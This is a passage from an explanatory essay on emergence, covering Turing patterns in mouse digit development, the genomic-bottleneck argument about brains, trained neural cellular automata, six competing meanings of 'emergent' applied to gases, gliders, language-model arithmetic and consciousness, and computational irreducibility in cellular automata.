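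The calculation also covers only the beginning of pattern formation. Krause and colleagues note that many waves often start to grow at once and compete, in which case this theory cannot predict the final spacing. Turing called the whole model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification", and pointed out that most development turns one pattern into another rather than starting from uniform tissue.

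### Testing the idea on fingers

A mouse's paw starts out shaped like a paddle. Around the eleventh day of development, a band of cells with an active gene called Sox9 starts to break up into stripes, which become digits, while the cells between them become soft tissue. In 2014 Jelena Raspopovic, Luciano Marcon and colleagues looked for the chemicals that cause the stripes.

*A Turing mechanism for digit development* (Cooper, 2015) describes how researchers searched for signals that rose and fell across the paddle either in step with Sox9 or opposite to it, as expected in a Turing system. The response to Bmp, a protein that cells release as a signal, was in step with Sox9, while the response to Wnt, another such protein, was opposite. The researchers then built a computer model in which Bmp switches Sox9 on, Sox9 shuts down the production of Bmp, and Sox9 and Wnt suppress each other. The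 model produced the digit stripes in a simulated limb and matched what happened to Sox9 when the researchers interfered with the signals. In cultured limb cells, for instance, a bead soaked in Bmp raised Sox9 activity nearby, and one soaked in Wnt lowered it. *LimbNET*, a platform for simulating limb development, has since rerun the model and reproduced both the five stripes and the bead results.

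The main rival to Turing's idea was positional information, which the biologist Lewis Wolpert set out in 1969. Cells in one place release a chemical whose concentration falls with distance, and other cells develop according to the concentration where they are. A cell might form one structure above 60% of the maximum concentration, another between 30% and 60%, and a third below 30%. This mechanism needs the location of the source to be set beforehand, whereas a Turing pattern can start anywhere.

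Malkmus, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *WNT signaling coordinately controls mouse limb bud outgrowth*, note that positional information cannot account for the repeating pattern of digits and gaps. A Turing pattern explains the repetition but not why a thumb differs from a little finger. The 2014 model combined the two ideas, because its Turing network produced realistic digits only when gradients of other signals adjusted it.

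To test how robust the pattern is, Malkmus and colleagues also injected pregnant mice with a drug that stops cells from releasing Wnt. Wnt activity in the embryos' limbs fell within six hours and recovered within about a day. While it was low, Sox9 activity spread and the stripes failed to form properly. A repeating pattern returned as Wnt activity recovered, but many forelimbs ended up with three or four digits instead of five. This may be because fewer waves fit into a smaller limb, as Turing's theory predicts, and the drug had reduced the activity of genes for cell division. But the drug also disturbed most of the other signals that control the limb's growth, so the experiment does not show which change caused the loss of digits.

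The joints within each finger provide evidence that something really diffuses. *Self-organized BMP signaling dynamics underlie the development and evolution of digit segmentation* (2024) cites experiments in which a foil barrier in the developing digit changed the proportions of the finger bones. Onimaru and colleagues (2016), in *The fin-to-limb transition as the re-organization of a Turing pattern*, found a similar arrangement of Bmp, Sox9 and Wnt in the fins of catsharks, where it makes spots. *The evolutionary origin of digit patterning* is more cautious, because the recent Turing models of digits rest on a mammal, a bird and a shark. The case for a Turing mechanism in the mouse paw is good, but it is too early to extend that case to limbs in general.

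### What evolution and the egg supply

Under Turing's equations, chemicals can form a pattern such as fingers only when they react and spread at suitable rates. In the worked example, a pattern forms when the inhibitor spreads eight times as fast as the activator, but not when it spreads seven times as fast. Turing suggested that genes shape the body by setting reaction rates, and natural selection has had a very long time to adjust those genes. For this reason, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) classes Turing patterns in organisms as "knowledge-in" emergence, in which evolution or learning draws structure from a complex environment.

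Development also needs a starting state. Turing took as given the number and positions of the cells and any chemical that had already marked where a leg should grow. Some of this starting state comes from the egg. For example, a mother fruit fly places the instructions for a protein called Bicoid at one end of each egg, and the resulting protein gradient determines which end of the embryo becomes the head.

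A recent experiment gives some idea of how much selection matters. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) simulated the growth of small neural networks from a single cell. One network, for example, had seven neurons and 13 connections. An artificial genome of 54 numbers determined how three chemicals spread and reacted, when cells divided and how their connections grew. The researchers generated 50,000 random genomes and tested how well each resulting network could balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. About 95% averaged fewer than 200 steps, and 769 networks, or 1.5%, were close to perfect.

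They then let the connections change with use. This helped many of the networks that were already fairly good, provided each had its own best settings, but did almost nothing for the bad ones. As with the 256 elementary automata, a local rule picked at random usually gives a poor result.

### A local rule that developers trained

In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues combined a cellular automaton with a neural network. Their automaton grows a small coloured figure, such as a lizard, from one cell, and some versions can regrow a part that the user erases.

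Each cell holds 16 numbers, four of which give its colour and opacity. At each step, a small network with 128 hidden units takes 48 inputs: the cell's 16 numbers, and how each one changes from left to right and from top to bottom among the cell's nearest neighbours. The network outputs an adjustment to each of the cell's 16 numbers. Every cell uses the same network, and each has a 50% chance of updating at any step, so the cells don't update in sync.

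This rule is fully local, but specifying it takes 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 network weights. To find them, the researchers repeatedly ran the automaton from its single cell, compared the result with the target picture, and corrected the weights using backpropagation through all the steps. At four bytes each, the weights take up about 33 kilobytes. An uncompressed 40-by-40-square picture takes about 6 kilobytes, so the rule here can take up more space than a plain copy of the figure it produces.

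The behaviour also depended on the training goal. When the researchers rewarded only growth, some figures later exploded or decayed. When they trained the figure to stay the same for a long time, it often gained some ability to repair itself. This ability was not a training goal, but it was close to the stability that training required. Reliable repair required training on damaged figures.

### The argument from the size of the genome

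The most ambitious use of biology in this debate concerns the brain:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion chemical letters. There are four kinds, so each carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
2. The genome specifies a human brain.
3. So a recipe of 750 megabytes or less can produce intelligence.

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that the human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to contain rules for wiring instead. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections in total. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about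 7,000 connections, which its genome could list in full.

A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire any number of neurons into a grid. Zador adds that such a brain would probably not be very interesting, and gives a better rule: find the network that plays Go as well as possible. That rule is also one sentence long, but following it takes an enormous search. We can therefore infer little from a recipe's length about how hard it was to find. Our own brains came from an evolutionary search over hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's estimate, countless quadrillions of animals.

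Genome size is also a poor measure of what a genome produces. The human genome is about average in length for a mammal, and the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as long as ours.

### Experiments on the genomic bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of wiring rules could give a network useful innate abilities. A large network did the task, such as recognising handwritten digits. A small network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and calculated the strength of their connection. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and then rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle 500 times for the digits.

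| Task | Compression | Correct before any further training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A "genome" of 1,973 numbers could replace the 636,010 in the digit network with a loss of only four percentage points in accuracy. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. After 3,500-fold compression, the network for the video game BeamRider still played almost perfectly from the start.

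Zador had also suggested that compressing a network through a bottleneck would keep its most general features and so help with new tasks. The results were mixed. A network that started with the ability to read digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. With photographs, compressing the first two layers helped the network learn to read house numbers, but compressing the last two layers slowed it down. On the original photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but learned no faster after that.

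A simulated cheetah provided the best evidence for Zador's idea. Without compression, it often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on its back. With compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. However, the compression in that experiment was only about fivefold.

Two newer studies extend the idea. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a small network to generate the wiring between copies of a module in a memory task. This required training far fewer parameters than adjusting each connection directly, and when the modules were small, the resulting networks also withstood random damage better. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) needed a generator that could wire a simulated brain to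 steer at every age, since a young animal has to survive while its brain is still growing. Training the generator only on the youngest or the oldest brain usually failed at other ages, but training it at three ages was often enough for all the ages in between.

These experiments show that short wiring rules can produce competent networks, but not that evolution works this way. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their method passes learned weights back into the genome, which does not happen in real inheritance. Their largest compression is also more than a hundred times smaller than the one Zador calculated for the human brain.

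### What the 750 megabytes leave out

DNA cannot build anything without a living cell to read it, and a human embryo also needs a womb. Computer scientists know a general form of this problem, in which the length of a description depends on the machine that decodes it. For example, a one-word command can start an enormous program if that program is already installed.

The experiments have the same gap. Medvid and colleagues' 54 numbers do not include the software that makes simulated cells divide. Fehrman and colleagues' generator produced only the connections between neurons, and they supplied each neuron's birth, position and reaction speed separately.

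So 750 megabytes underestimates what a brain requires, though it is hard to say by how much. The missing part is unlikely to be a wiring diagram, because the genome encodes the proteins that carry out most of a cell's functions, and a mouse's cells use much the same machinery as ours to build a very different brain. Zador's main conclusion, that brains grow from rules much shorter than a list of their connections, still holds.

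Learning is a bigger problem for the argument, at least as applied to adult human intelligence. Zador stresses how much animals can do without it. A colt walks within hours, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species. But Zador also describes abilities for which genes supply only the framework. Rats, for example, are born ready to form a map of their surroundings but have to explore to fill it in. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise counts the mechanisms of learning among the things the genome encodes. A mathematician learns theorems through years of teaching and reading, and the genome's 750 megabytes contain none of that material.

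Zador's comparison suggests that the short program that defines and trains a language model is not equivalent to a genome, which affects how far the argument carries over to these models. In an animal, evolution extracts regularities from the world over many generations, and learning extracts more within one lifetime. The training of an artificial network has to do both jobs. A genome already reflects what evolution extracted, while a training program starts with random weights, and what it can eventually produce depends heavily on the data that developers give it.

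## What "emergent" means

People call gliders, fingers, brains and the arithmetic of language models emergent, but the word has at least six meanings, and two of them exclude each other. We can compare these meanings on four cases: the temperature of a gas, a glider moving alone across the Game of Life, a language model's ability to add three-digit numbers, and conscious experience, such as what it is like to see red.

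### New behaviour in large collections

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter, including brains, obeys the same few fundamental laws. But he argued that tracing everything back to those laws is much easier than starting from them and working out the rest. Physicists took another 30 years to explain superconductivity, in which a cold metal loses all electrical resistance, although they already had every law they needed. Anderson concluded that chemistry, biology and psychology each need their own laws and concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the fundamental ones.

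Anderson's main argument concerns symmetry. A molecule of ammonia is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics do not favour this pyramid over its mirror image, with the nitrogen underneath, and the nitrogen flips between the two sides about 30 billion times a second. Over any longer period, ammonia favours neither shape. Heavier molecules flip less often. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate, and when Anderson wrote, nobody had measured any flipping in phosphorus trifluoride. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms twists in one direction and never reverses. Some crystals have a lopsided electric charge that would take longer than the age of the universe to reverse by itself.

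The same symmetrical laws govern the crystal and ammonia, but the crystal itself is less symmetrical than those laws. Physicists call this broken symmetry. To predict how the crystal behaves, they have to start from its actual shape, which they can't know from the laws alone.

By this test, the temperature of a gas is not emergent, because Anderson excludes gases as too symmetrical. A glider in the Game of Life fails the test too. It travels along only one diagonal although the rule treats all four alike, but the five starting squares already determine its direction. The rule never breaks a symmetry by itself, so if the left half of the grid mirrors the right half at the start, it always will. The glider's direction also doesn't depend on size, the property that separates a crystal from ammonia.

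To apply the idea to three-digit addition, someone would have to identify a symmetry that large networks break and small ones keep, and a test score does not reveal one. Anderson was wary of stretching the idea this far, warning that there may be no useful parallel between the simplest physical cases and truly complex biological or cultural ones, except that in both it is far easier to take a system apart than to predict it from its parts.

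### Behaviour that someone has to simulate

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau wanted to keep two ideas that seem to conflict: small-scale processes produce everything an emergent phenomenon does, yet the phenomenon is somehow independent of them. He called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the system's starting state, any outside influences and the rule for its parts, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule one step at a time.

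The R pentomino is a pattern of five live squares in the Game of Life. After 100 steps it has turned into five small blocks, a blinking row of three, a glider and some unstable debris. After 150 steps there are three blocks and two gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

Surprisingly, a lone glider fails Bedau's test. Its motion repeats every four steps, so we can calculate its position after four million steps without running them. The temperature of a gas fails too. For a gas of single atoms,

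$$T = \frac{2E}{3Nk}$$

where $E$ is the total energy of the atoms' motion, $N$ is the number of atoms and $k$ is a constant of nature. In a sealed, insulated box, collisions pass energy from atom to atom but leave the total unchanged. One line of arithmetic therefore gives the temperature at any later time, once the gas has settled, and nobody has to follow a single collision.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that Bedau's definition also counts pure noise as emergent. If a grid in the Game of Life fills with a random-looking pattern, we may well have to simulate it to learn exactly which squares are live, but nobody would call the result emergent. Berenstain therefore also requires the large-scale state to be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every square.

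Berenstain's example is a grid of 144 squares, of which 28 are black. A plain list takes 144 bits, one for each square. Berenstain says that naming only the black squares would take 29 bits, which is a mistake, because each address takes about seven bits and 28 addresses take about 200. But the conclusion that the grid can be described in fewer than 144 bits still holds. If we number every possible arrangement of 28 black squares, about 99 bits are enough to identify this one, plus eight to give the number 28.

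Berenstain intends this standard to be easy to meet, and only completely random states fail it. Proving that a pattern meets the standard is also easier than proving that it fails. Finding a shorter description proves that a pattern is compressible, but no general procedure can find the shortest one, so a pattern that looks random may have a short description that nobody has found.

The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects, on different grounds, that if a large-scale state is just the arrangement of the parts, then the need to simulate it is a fact about calculation and does not show that anything new exists. Berenstain replies that some limits on calculation reflect the nature of what is being calculated. Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list yields every truth of arithmetic, and few people regard that as merely a human shortcoming. Bedau would not be troubled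 if Wilson were right that nothing new exists, because he meant the definition to be "metaphysically innocent", with no ingredient beyond the parts and their interactions.

Three-digit addition is a hard case. We could find out how many sums a network gets right by running it on all 810,000 pairs of numbers from 100 to 999. Whether there is a quicker way depends on whether anyone can work out the network's method from its weights, and a high score doesn't show whether they can.

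### Properties that nobody could deduce

Strong emergence is much more radical. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a large-scale phenomenon strongly emergent if the truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from the truths about the parts. The philosopher C. D. Broad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, described the idea in 1925, before it had that name. He wrote that the parts of a whole could completely determine its properties, even though nobody could deduce those properties from how the parts behave alone or in other wholes.

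Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that we can consistently imagine a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness. If both arguments are right, the physical facts do not imply the facts about experience, and nature must contain extra laws that connect the two. Both arguments rest on intuitions about what someone with complete physical knowledge could work out, and nobody has had such knowledge.

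Bedau, discussing a similar definition by Timothy O'Connor, calls strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and doubts that any science needs it. Strong emergence is also hard to test. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that researchers cannot turn "deducible in principle" into a criterion they can apply to a particular model or dataset.

The other three cases are easier. The temperature of a gas follows from the speeds of its molecules, and a glider's path follows from the rule and the starting squares. A language model's answer to a sum follows from its weights, the text of the question, the arithmetic in its units and the software's method of picking a token. A person could in principle work out the answer this way by hand, though it would take an extremely long time, and computers do it whenever anyone uses the model.

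On Bedau's definition, a strongly emergent state cannot also be weakly emergent, although the labels suggest that it must be. A weakly emergent state could be derived by simulation, while a strongly emergent one could not be derived at all. Chalmers uses "weak emergence" for anything unexpected given the rules, so a glider is a clear example for Chalmers but not for Bedau.

### A shorter description that still predicts

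We could also ask whether a system has a simpler description that works by itself. Scientists who study fluids use a few quantities, such as pressure, and the laws that connect them, instead of following each molecule. Replacing the details with a few summary variables is called coarse-graining, and laws that predict those variables without going back to the details form an effective theory. Quanta Magazine compares such a theory to the software on a laptop, which runs without keeping track of the electrons in the circuits. Krakauer and colleagues argue that any claim of emergence requires, at minimum, a coarse-graining that shortens the description of a system and still predicts what it will do.

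Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, describe the simplest version in terms of a map from detailed states to summaries. Write $x$ for the complete state of a system, $f$ for the map that turns it into a summary, $U$ for one step of the detailed rule and $V$ for one step of the simpler theory. The simpler theory works if

$$f(U(x)) = V(f(x))$$

We can either run the detailed system and then summarise the result, or summarise first and run the simpler theory, and both must give the same answer. For a lone glider, $x$ is the state of every square on the grid and $f$ gives the glider's position. Let $U$ be four steps of the Game of Life, and let $V$ move the position one square along the diagonal. To find the glider after 400 steps, we can apply the rule to the whole grid 400 times, or move the position 100 squares along the diagonal. This shortcut makes a lone glider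 emergent in this sense, and it is also why the glider fails Bedau's test. The shortcut stops working if the glider hits something, and then we need a larger theory that includes collisions.

The temperature of a gas qualifies as well. Heating a sealed, rigid container of ordinary gas from 300 to 330 degrees above absolute zero raises the pressure by a tenth, regardless of how the individual molecules move. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2026) uses temperature as an example of emergence, along with magnetism and herd immunity. *Emergent Properties*, a notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, classes temperature as emergent only in the weakest sense, because it is a property of the whole that no molecule has, and physicists can explain it entirely from the molecules and predict it well in advance. But Shalizi's own definition of emergence is similar. Under that definition, one set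 of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other and can be predicted more efficiently. Shalizi proved that the temperature and pressure of a simple gas meet these conditions.

The efficiency condition is necessary because the equation alone is too easy to satisfy. If $f$ gives every possible state the same label, the summary never changes and the simpler theory is always right, but we learn nothing from it. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, the verdict therefore depends on which coarse-graining is used and which property is compared before and after it. Calculators have an excellent effective theory, arithmetic, but hardly anyone calls them emergent, because engineers designed them to work that way. Krakauer and colleagues therefore treat a good coarse-graining as necessary but not sufficient for emergence.

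Rosas (2026), in *Symmetry as a common origin of hierarchical emergence and abstraction*, traces the existence of such simpler descriptions to symmetries in the way a system changes. Suppose that each unit in a network responds to all the others in the same way, so that swapping any two makes no difference. Then the number of units that are on now is enough to predict how many will be on next, regardless of which ones they are. Unlike Anderson, who looked at symmetries that large systems break, Rosas shows that the symmetries a system keeps can produce several levels of description, one above another.

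In *The Logic of Emergence*, Wolpert and Krakauer (2026) start from a broader idea of emergence, that sciences working at different scales seem to need different mathematical languages and theories. They apply model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal languages relate to the things they describe, to pairs such as genetics and chemistry, or psychology and neurobiology. Anderson had arranged the sciences roughly in a line, from particle physics up to the social sciences. Wolpert and Krakauer find that the same fields can be ordered in several ways, each of which may leave some pairs unranked, as a family tree does with cousins. Under another relation, one that allows loops, all the fields may have to collapse into one. So there may be no single answer to which science is higher-level.

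Krakauer and colleagues would call a network's three-digit addition emergent only if there were evidence for an effective theory of how it adds, however high its score. When people add 457 and 268 on paper, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens and another from the tens to the hundreds. A network might contain a few internal quantities that play the role of those carried digits. If researchers could predict the network's answers, including its mistakes, from these quantities alone, they would have such a theory.

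This account covers consciousness only partly. Krakauer and colleagues describe everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a successful effective theory, since it often predicts what people will do without any neuroscience. But it predicts only actions and words, so Chalmers could accept all of this and still deny that the theory explains what red looks like.

### Two meanings from AI research

In research on language models, "emergent" gained a meaning that depends on comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those "not present in smaller-scale models but are present in large-scale models", as quoted by Krakauer and colleagues. Under this definition, we therefore cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. For example, accuracy on three-digit addition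 was 1% in a model with 6 billion weights, 8% in one with 13 billion and 80% in one with 175 billion.

An ability can be absent in small models and present in large ones without being unpredictable, because some other measurement may predict when it will appear. Similarly, a child who cannot reach a shelf at four may reach it easily at eight, and the parents could have used a height chart to estimate when. The definition's two claims, that an ability appears only in larger models and that its appearance cannot be predicted from smaller ones, therefore need separate evidence.

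This is the only one of the six meanings in which an ability is emergent because of how it arrives. Strictly, Wei and colleagues' wording requires a failed extrapolation rather than a sudden jump. But extrapolation usually fails because of a jump, and most of the roughly 100 papers in Berti and colleagues' survey equate emergence with a discontinuous appearance. Anderson mentions sharp phase transitions in very large systems, but the series from ammonia to sugar is gradual, and Anderson's argument does not depend on a jump. Krakauer and colleagues include rapid change among five possible signs of emergence, but state that discontinuity is not required.

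A jump in performance also does not prove that a network has reorganised itself internally. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last part is in place. Its performance jumps when that part is added, but this does not make the program emergent.

Other researchers call an ability emergent if developers did not explicitly train the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues list studies that use the word this way for understanding numbers, reasoning by analogy and legal reasoning. CSET similarly describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

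It is hard to decide what counts as explicit training. Developers may not have intended to teach an early language model to add, but its training text contained sums, and giving "725" a higher probability after "457 + 268 =" lowered its loss on that text. Next-token prediction therefore rewarded correct addition. If the developers then train a new model with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems, its addition is not emergent in this sense, even if it uses the same internal method as the earlier model.

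### How one meaning slides into another

The table applies the six meanings to the four cases. "Not shown" means that the usual evidence for the case, such as a test score, does not establish whether that meaning applies.

| What makes something emergent | Temperature of a gas | Lone glider | Three-digit addition | Conscious experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken symmetry in a large system (Anderson) | No | No | Not shown | Not shown |
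| Derivable, but only by simulation (Bedau); also compressible (Berenstain) | No | No | Not shown | No, if Chalmers is right |
| Not deducible even in principle (Chalmers) | No | No | No | Yes, according to Chalmers |
| A coarse-graining with an effective theory (Krakauer and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Partly: behaviour but perhaps not experience |
| Absent in small models, present in large ones, not predicted (Wei and colleagues) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes | Does not apply |
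| Not explicitly trained for | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Depends on what counts as training | Unclear, since evolution may have selected for it |

No case is emergent in every sense. Three-digit addition has a plain "yes" in only one row, and neither the gas nor the glider has a "yes" there. Even within AI research, the word has different meanings. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a transformer that researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal summary of the board, which the researchers called emergent although they had not compared models of different sizes. It may be emergent in the coarse-graining sense, though a later study found something closer to a large collection of rough rules than a compact summary.

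If we forget that these are different meanings, an argument like this can look sound:

1. Three-digit addition is emergent, because small models could not do it and a large one could.
2. Emergent properties are new in kind, and nobody can reduce them to the parts.
3. So the large model's addition is new in kind, and nobody can reduce it to the network's units and weights.

Step 1 uses Wei and colleagues' definition. Step 2 adds the idea of novelty from Anderson and the idea of irreducibility from Chalmers. A rise in score from 8% to 80% doesn't establish either one. The large model may have found a new method, or it may use the small model's method more reliably. In both cases, every answer it gives follows from its weights. Anderson would not have accepted step 2, since *More Is Different* starts from the premise that everything reduces to fundamental laws.

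Confusing these senses of "emergent" can also make conscious machines seem closer than the evidence allows. The claim that consciousness emerges from neurons is about the relation between a brain and experience, while the "emergent abilities" of language models are identified by comparing test scores between models. The shared word is therefore no reason to think that a large enough model may become conscious, though someone might have other reasons to expect conscious machines.

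Critics can make the opposite mistake. If a different way of scoring the addition test turned the jump into a steady climb that anyone could have extrapolated, the ability would no longer be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense. But the network might still have formed internal variables that provide an effective theory of its addition, and it might still have learned to add without any developer setting out to teach it.

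### Whether the word explains anything

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that the noun "emergence" is useless even when people use it consistently. An emergent phenomenon is commonly defined as large-scale behaviour that arises from the interaction of many smaller parts. He argues that this definition, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark, so someone who calls a market crash emergent has said only that it isn't a quark.

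Yudkowsky's second charge is that calling something emergent doesn't help us predict anything. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent has no new expectations about how any mind will behave, but may feel that the question has been answered and stop asking. Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word from a sentence to see whether anything changes. "A language model's arithmetic is an emergent property of its units" becomes "a language model's arithmetic is a property of its units", with no obvious loss of meaning.

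Yudkowsky does not object, however, to the verb phrase "emerges from" if a specific model follows, as when chemists explain how chemical behaviour arises from the interactions of atoms. The model is then the explanation, and people can check it.

Chalmers had similarly complained that the term was too broad. If emergence only means that a whole has properties that its parts lack, then filing cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties, so he looked for a narrower definition. *Emergence Spirals*, a reply to Yudkowsky, agrees that people can overuse the word, but defends it for patterns that we can reduce to mechanisms.

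One defence is that the word indicates what kind of explanation to look for. A traffic jam may start with an accident, but it may also form without one, when one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the effect travels back along the road. If we call a jam emergent, we mean that it is of the second kind, and we are predicting that there is no wreck at the front. Similarly, people once thought that the queen directed a bee colony, and to call the colony's order emergent is to say that no one directs it.

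This answers the charge that the word never excludes anything, but it helps little with language models, because both sides already agree that no programmer wrote the rules for addition into the weights. Chalmers tries to define the word more narrowly, but his definition is also hard to apply to these models. It excludes an ordinary business program, because the programmer supplies the complexity by arranging simple parts in a complicated way. It includes neural networks on the grounds that their units combine simply, which is harder to say of a network with billions of separately trained weights.

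Another defence of "emergent" is that it can mark the places where a higher-level theory is available, which we should not take for granted. Engineers can predict the flow of water through a pipe without knowing where its molecules are, but there may be no way to summarise a grid of random squares. Physicists who call fluid behaviour emergent in this sense are claiming, perhaps wrongly, that it can be predicted without tracking each molecule.

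This criticism therefore applies to some meanings more than others. It is strongest against "not explicitly trained for", which covers most of what the earlier language models could do and doesn't help predict what the next one will do. Wei and colleagues' definition excludes abilities that improve predictably, but calling an ability emergent in this sense means only that a forecast failed. It doesn't explain why the forecast failed or predict which ability will come next. Strong emergence excludes nearly everything except consciousness, and no experiment could confirm it. Bedau's definition excludes the gas and the glider, but applying it requires showing that no shortcut exists, which is usually much harder than finding one.

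Broken symmetry avoids the charge where it applies, because physicists can say which symmetry a crystal breaks and derive consequences such as its rigidity and the sound waves that travel through it. For language models, the coarse-graining sense avoids the charge best, provided that whoever uses the word names the variables and the laws that connect them. "The model's addition is emergent" then becomes a claim such as "this internal quantity acts as the digit carried from the units to the tens". Researchers could test that claim by setting the quantity to zero while the model adds 457 and 268. If the claim is right, the model should lose the carry and answer 715, so an answer of 725 would be evidence against the claim.

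## Does a simple rule make behaviour unpredictable?

The R pentomino starts from five squares and follows the short rule of the Game of Life, yet Bedau knew of no way to learn its fate except to run it. If language models are like this, nobody can know what a larger one will be able to do until someone has built it. The argument has four steps:

1. Automata that behave in complicated ways are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find the outcome than to run them step by step.
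2. So nobody can predict what such a process will do without running it.
3. Neural networks, and the training that produces them, are irreducible too.
4. So nobody can foresee a network's abilities before training it.

Some automata have shortcuts. Under Rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. To find out whether a cell will be black after 1,000 steps, we only need to check whether it and the 1,000 cells on either side are all black at the start. Wolfram hypothesises, based on experiments, that most automata in classes 3 and 4 have no such shortcut. In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one elementary rule, Rule 110 (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*). The proof depends on Rule 110's universality, because no single method can tell, for every program, whether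 it will ever stop.

### Wolfram's small models of machine learning

The best-developed case for step 3 is Wolfram's August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, which replaces the neural network with a simpler system called a "rule array". This is a cellular automaton in which each cell, at each step, is assigned one of two rules, such as Rule 4 or Rule 146. These assignments play the part of a network's weights. Wolfram trained the array by repeatedly flipping one assignment at random and keeping the change unless it took the result further from the goal.

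One goal was a pattern that grows from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps, and the method found arrays that produced it. With arrays built from two logical operations and a target of 30 steps, one run took 1,705 attempted changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. After 50,000 changes, another array had learned a simple mathematical function. The input was the position of a black cell in the first row, and the output was its position in the last row.

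The successful arrays looked messy. An engineer could get the right lifetime by putting one copy of the second rule in a well-chosen place, but the random search usually missed this solution and found complicated ones that differed from run to run. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated behaviour that happens to do the job, rather than building mechanisms we can understand. He sees a trade-off, because we can know in advance what a system will do only if it is reducible, and a reducible system cannot make the richest use of computation.

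The experiments show that training can succeed without producing a design people can follow, but not that the results are irreducible. Wolfram infers irreducibility mostly from how complicated the results look. Training also provides a shortcut for predicting behaviour. Anyone who knows that the search for a 50-step pattern succeeded can say, without running the array, when the pattern will die. Similarly, if a network adds reliably, we can predict most of its answers by doing the sums ourselves, however complicated its weights are.

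This shortcut covers only what the training achieved. When Wolfram gave the function-learning array every possible first row, including kinds not used in training, the most common result was an all-white row, which means no answer. The next most common results were two correct values of the function, 0 and 1.

### Predicting blocks instead of cells

Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such pockets in all 256 elementary automata. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells, summarised each block as a single colour, and looked for a rule that could predict the blocks' colours without using the cells.

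The test is the one that Carroll and Parola use for an effective theory, except that the blocks take one step while the cells take $N$:

$$f(U^N(x)) = V(f(x))$$

Here $U$ is the original rule, $f$ is the summary and $V$ is the rule for blocks. Israeli and Goldenfeld required the two sides to match exactly for every starting row $x$.

Their main example is Rule 146, a class 3 rule whose patterns look random:

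| Now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can group cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. We want to know which blocks will be black three steps from now.

Three neighbouring cells depend on five cells in the row before, which form three overlapping triples. For all three cells to turn black, each triple must be 111, 100 or 001. If the first triple is 001, the second begins with 01, and no triple that begins with 01 gives black. If the first is 100, the second must be 001, and then the third begins with 01. So the first must be 111. The second then begins with 11, so it must also be 111, and so must the third. Three neighbouring black cells can therefore come only from five black cells, those five only from seven, and those seven only from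 nine.

Conversely, nine black cells in a row always leave the middle seven black after one step, the middle five after two, and the middle three after three. Nine cells are exactly one block and its two neighbours, so a block will be black after three steps if it and both its neighbours are black now, and white otherwise. This is Rule 128, the rule with the easy shortcut.

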